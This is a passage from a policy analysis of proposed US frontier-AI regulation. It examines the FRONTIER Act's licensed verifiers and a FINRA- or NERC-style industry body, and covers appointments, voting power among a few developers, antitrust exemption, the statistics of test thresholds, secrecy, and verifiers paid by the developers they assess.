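The Fifth Circuit did not accept this argument in the horseracing case. In April 2026, a federal district court also rejected Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA, which had by then changed its rules on expulsion, according to Hoefer. The objection would apply more strongly to Thomas's body, which would write and enforce binding rules, than to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, which would mostly advise.

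Morgan's concern about appointments matters for legitimacy even if the courts reject his legal argument. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers, without a Senate vote. The Constitution lets Congress allow this for lower-ranking officers. But this official would decide which private organisations may judge the most powerful AI models, and would help determine how much risk the public bears. Senate confirmation would give elected representatives a say in the choice with few drawbacks, although it could leave the post vacant for longer.

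### A handful of developers

FINRA's roughly 3,200 member firms elect seven of its governors, so a single firm has little influence. An AI body might start with five developers. If each could cast one vote for every industry seat, any three could together fill all the seats. If the body instead used a NERC-style ballot with equal votes and a two-thirds majority, a new standard would need four votes, and any two developers could block it. Two companies whose models scored 50% on the pathogen test could keep the test's threshold at 60%.

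Thomas implicitly recognises this problem by accepting that each founding developer may need its own seat until the membership grows. The independent governors would therefore be the main check on the industry from the start, yet a majority of industry governors could refuse any new independent governor.

Thomas expects rivalry to help, since each developer wants its competitors examined and some company will usually gain from enforcing a given rule. This is plausible when developers' costs differ, but less so when a rule would delay all of them, as a stricter biology test might. Hoefer and Thomas agree that members should not decide who has to join, because established companies could set the membership criteria to suit themselves.

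A small group of competitors that agrees on when to release products can also look like a cartel. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the central limit on self-regulation of AI. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. The exemption would make public approval more important, because it would remove a legal deterrent to developers agreeing on terms that suit them all.

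### Standards that officials may be unable to judge

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn that frontier assessment is not yet a settled science. They write that benchmarks become too easy as models improve, that nobody reports the uncertainty in test results, and that a certificate issued on one day means little for a system that keeps changing. Their article appeared on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and two of the three previously held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

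A model that could correctly answer 40% of questions like those on the pathogen test would, by chance, score anywhere from about 30% to 50% on most 100-question tests, and from about 37% to 43% on most 1,000-question tests. An official who approved the 40% threshold without asking how many questions the test contained would not know how often it would miss a dangerous model.

An official who couldn't design the test could at least ask such questions. In CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, Christopher Covino proposes NERC as a model for AI, and his plan requires a technically competent supervising agency. Without one, the government would mostly be approving whatever the private body decided.

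Secrecy makes outside review harder. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset, but tests of frontier models will. The public could comment on a 40% threshold but could not safely see the test questions behind it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish redacted assessment reports, but the reports that the Under Secretary receives would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders would therefore depend heavily on what developers leave unredacted.

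Nguyen and colleagues propose defining three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of capabilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues also propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and stating openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

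### Verifiers paid by the developers they assess

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and retain their verifiers. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. FINRA's arbitrators have a similar incentive, and Egan and colleagues estimated that competition for appointments shifted their decisions in the industry's favour.

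Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer. If a critical report gives the developer a 20% chance of leaving, the report costs the verifier an expected $4 million a year. If a lenient report adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a licence worth $100 million, it costs an expected $1 million. Leniency would be more profitable unless it raised the chance of revocation by more than four percentage points. The Under Secretary could raise that chance by ordering frequent extra assessments, since a verifier could lose its licence if officials found that a model it had approved was too risky, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

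The bill protects the annual auditor's independence better than the verifier's. A developer may not tie an auditor's pay to the result of the audit, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill has no equivalent bans for verifiers, although their job is harder and more important, and it does not restrict developers from switching between them. It leaves these matters to the conflict-of-interest regulations.

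Nguyen and colleagues would separate the funding more thoroughly. Only neutral sources outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The FRONTIER Act makes access a legal duty, which is stronger than a contract, but it does not separate the funding.

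Neutral funding would remove a conflict of interest, but verifiers would still lack a democratic mandate, as RAND's unelected staff do. An official would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The funding would also depend on Congress or private donors, who could withdraw it.

Funding could also affect acceptance abroad. Frazier suggests that other countries may trust an independent body more than one the U.S. government runs alone, but Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body funded by the industry. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting funding for work on privacy and other rights. People outside the industry could then help shape a standard before an official had to approve it.
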